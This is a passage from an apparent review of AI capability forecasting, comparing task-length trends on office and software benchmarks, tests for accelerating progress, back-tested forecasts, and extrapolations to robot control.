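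### Office tasks: a wave or a tide

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, question something else, the use of task length to measure progress at all. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested language models on written work from nearly every kind of American job:

1. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation does. They kept tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time.
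2. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task, of about 150 words, with all the information needed to do it.
3. A pool of 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote responses of up to 700 words.
4. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five responses each on a nine-point scale, without being told that an AI had written them. They also estimated how long the task would take a person.

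A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. Across about 60,000 ratings of 6,648 tasks, 60% of responses reached that level.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The log-odds of success were 0.27 lower for tasks that took ten times as long, which is enough to take a 60% success rate down to 53%. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's software data in a similar way, the drop was 1.08, enough to take 60% down to 34%. In METR's own curves, which are fitted to each model separately, success falls even faster as tasks get longer.

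The slope determines how automation would feel to workers. If it is steep, a small improvement takes AI from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, which the researchers call a crashing wave. If it is shallow, success rises gradually on tasks of all lengths, like a tide. Their results look like a tide, and in half of the 22 job families, task length had no statistically significant relation to success.

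The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in summer 2025. The failure rate halves every 2.19 to 2.76 years, depending on task length. But the length of tasks that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's software tasks.

Those two figures describe the same progress, and Mertens and colleagues trust the first more. When the curve of success against task length is nearly flat, a tiny rise in success moves the 50% crossing to much longer tasks. The task length then doubles quickly even though hardly any more work gets done.

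The study's yearly gains of 7.9 to 10 percentage points amount to about 0.42 in log-odds. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. If success on the office tasks fell as steeply with length, the same yearly gains would give a doubling time of about 17 months instead of 2.7. The software tasks' doubling time of 131 days corresponds to a gain of about 1.7 in log-odds a year. Performance on them therefore improved about four times as fast in log-odds as on the office tasks, although the horizon doubled more slowly.

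METR's defenders can object that the study leaves out much of what makes long work hard. Every example fits in a paragraph, and every answer fits in 700 words. A two-day task in an office might involve searching through files, asking colleagues and fixing earlier mistakes, but here the model only has to write the final text. METR's nearly flat slope for questions about long videos probably has a similar cause.

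Mertens and colleagues tested some other explanations for the flat slope. Workers' time estimates are rough, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope as steep as METR's. Removing the shortest software tasks from METR's data barely changed METR's slope. They concede that their survey leaves out work involving outside files or repeated conversations, which is probably the most important difference between the two studies. The flat slope is therefore good evidence about single written answers but much weaker evidence about whole projects.

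If the trend continues, models will complete 88% to 97% of these tasks acceptably by 2030, and do better work than an average worker on 78% to 91% of them. The researchers consider this a fast scenario, because companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power as quickly as they have in the past.

In this forecast, the odds of success grow exponentially, doubling about every 20 months, so the success rate follows an S-curve towards 100%. The success rate can therefore level off while the odds keep growing at the same pace. By contrast, Ge and colleagues predict a plateau in the horizon, which has no built-in maximum.

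### Testing for a change of slope

Growth can also change speed without levelling off. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one bend and found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold. To check for false alarms, they ran the same method on artificial data in which progress never accelerated. The method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

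Epoch AI later extended the series and found a similar change, from about 8 index points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. It cautions that estimates for models from before 2023, which help determine the earlier slope, are very uncertain.

A curve with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, since it has more freedom. For that reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves predict data they haven't seen. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest results, measured their errors over the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. They did this for four measures:

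| Measure | Best predictor |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | separate lines for models with and without reasoning training |
| METR's time horizon, as a logarithm | the same |
| An index of mathematics tests | the same |
| An index of WeirdML, a machine-learning test | a single straight line |

On the first three measures, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its exact size. The three results aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI's index contains several of the same mathematics tests.

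WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also notes that the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change in the trend.

Programming and mathematics are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in other kinds of work. In robot control, a simulator can check whether a bowl is on a plate, but in a real kitchen a person has to check and then put the bowl back for the next attempt.

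A steeper trend may not last. Companies could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly at first because it used only a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Ho and colleagues also tested their method on past data. They fitted a line to the record-setting models up to September 2024 and compared it with the following year's results, which were slightly higher than the line predicted. They chose that cutoff as a hard case, because every model that set a record after it was a reasoning model. The result is respectable, given that the line was fitted without any data from the biggest change in training in years.

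Their forecast from late 2025 is for October 2028, when capability will reach about 4.4 units if it keeps rising by 0.55 units a year. They convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, because their formula converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours, nearly a full working year. The forecast is on course so far, as Epoch AI's September 2026 rate of 14 points a year is close to the 13 it implies.

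METR's first trend, a doubling every 207 days, would have taken the time horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 to a little over three hours a year later. The faster trend that METR had already noticed in the 2024 models, a doubling about every four months, would have given seven to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. METR's margins of error are wide for tasks this long, but both forecasts seem to have been too low.

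Both back-tests cover a period in which progress sped up, so it isn't surprising that straight-line forecasts came out too low. The back-tests don't show how such forecasts would do in a slowdown. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which checks METR's trend against later models, likewise cautions that this check can't validate the trend's future path.

In July 2025, METR also suggested, more loosely, that horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years even in areas where models could then only do tasks that take people seconds or minutes. Computer use, where the horizon was then one to three minutes, is the best test of this so far. Growing from two minutes to an eight-hour working day in five years would take about eight doublings, or one every seven and a half months.

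By June 2026, computer use had reached about 20 minutes, well ahead of that pace. If it doubled every four to five months, it would reach eight hours in 2028 and a 40-hour week late that year or early in 2029. The 20-minute figure is a rough estimate, but the prediction has held up well in this domain.

Expert panels are much harder to check. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes as a basic weakness of the field. Experts' answers can also change a lot between surveys. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. These changes suggest that respondents came to see the earlier forecasts as too late, but no outcome has confirmed either set.

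The latest panel results have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the forecast doesn't cover robots. It also can't be scored for a long time.

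### Extending the trend to robots

One can forecast robot control by extending its short record or by applying a growth rate from software. The most recent record shows why extending the short record is risky.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models on controlling a real two-armed robot in six tasks from RoboDojo, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. Each model chose hand poses and could take at most 40 actions per trial. Each model and setting had 20 trials per task, or 120 in total. Trials earned partial credit for each stage completed, and GPT-6 Astra graded all of them from video, including its own.

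Between July and October 2026, the record score doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. Removing one record-setting model at a time gave estimates between 44.3 and 61.1 days. Part of this uncertainty arises because Gemini 4 Argon beat Claude Opus 5.5 by only 0.13 points, so it may not have set a true record.

The rate is less well established than the interval suggests. The strongest models scored 45% to 48%. One more doubling would take them to about 95% before the end of the year, and a second would exceed the maximum of 100%. The scores also include partial credit, which hides how rarely the robots finished a whole task. In 180 attempts to stand two bottles upright, the nine models stood up one bottle six times and never both.

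Still, the rise is evidence that improvements in general models carry over to robots. All the models used the same arms, cameras and limits. The older GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasps, while the strongest models did so in about a third. Stronger models were also better at noticing and correcting for a sagging arm or a misleading camera angle. Over the same months, the best speed rose 4.4-fold and the lowest cost per completed stage fell 6.2-fold.

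The main argument for applying software growth rates to robots is that one general ability may improve both. If so, robot control may trail software by a few years and still advance at a similar pace, as computer use has done. The odds of success also double faster on BEHAVIOR (every five months) than on the office tasks (every 20 months), although the benchmarks' slopes differ.

A common objection to extending the trends to robots is that training data is scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written, whereas someone has to record each robot demonstration. Doubling the 1,950 hours of demonstrations from the second BEHAVIOR Challenge would take another 1,950 hours of people steering robots. But Tang and colleagues' Qwen model learned LIBERO from practice in simulators alone, so computing power can replace some of the missing data, at least for short tasks that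 a simulator reproduces well. Cloth, liquids and tight-fitting plugs are much harder to simulate.

A new language model doesn't improve a robot's hardware. Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) lists the design of components and their integration into a robot's body among the field's main engineering challenges, alongside algorithms. In Leet and colleagues' tests, the bottles stood near the limit of the arms' reach, which left few ways to grip and turn them. After a model pinched the thin wall of a bowl, the gripper's reading was the same as if it had missed. The better models checked their grip by lifting the bowl. Better control can help the same robot do more, but it can't lengthen the robot's arms or add a sense of touch.

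Robots also need to be far more reliable than the 50% success rate used in METR's time horizon, because some of their failures can't be undone. On the physical tasks of Table30, the best model succeeded 50.3% of the time in January 2026, and the odds of success double every six to twelve months. At that rate, the best model would reach 99% after 6.6 more doublings, between spring 2029 and summer 2032. Reaching 99.9% would take a further 3.3 doublings, or another 20 to 40 months.

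Even these dates assume that the last few percent will follow the same trend, and the long standstill on LIBERO shows that they may not. They also apply only to 30 known tasks that developers can train for. There is no trend to extend yet for unfamiliar homes and factories, where every system in the RoboColosseum test did poorly.

Speed and cost may limit robots even where the models succeed. Leet and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups with real robot arms, but each attempt took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. Both are falling fast, so they are weaker objections than hardware or reliability.

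The software rate is a reasonable guess for how fast robots will get better at deciding what to do and where to reach. It is probably too fast for precise contact and for reliability above 99%, where hardware and physical testing limit progress.

Published forecasts about robots are rare, and the clearest ones from 2026 come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In June, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was 13 August 2030, though it came from only 19 forecasters. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain had found that robots connecting cables inside a PC were still severely limited, even in the lab. If the forecast is right, precise assembly will go from that stage to a product on sale in about four and a half years.

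In July, 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* put the chance at 74% that such a robot will be able to learn new tasks from video and cost under $20,000. That is a larger group, but much of the question is about price, and many robots already cost less than $20,000. A cheap robot that learns from video but often fails could still qualify.
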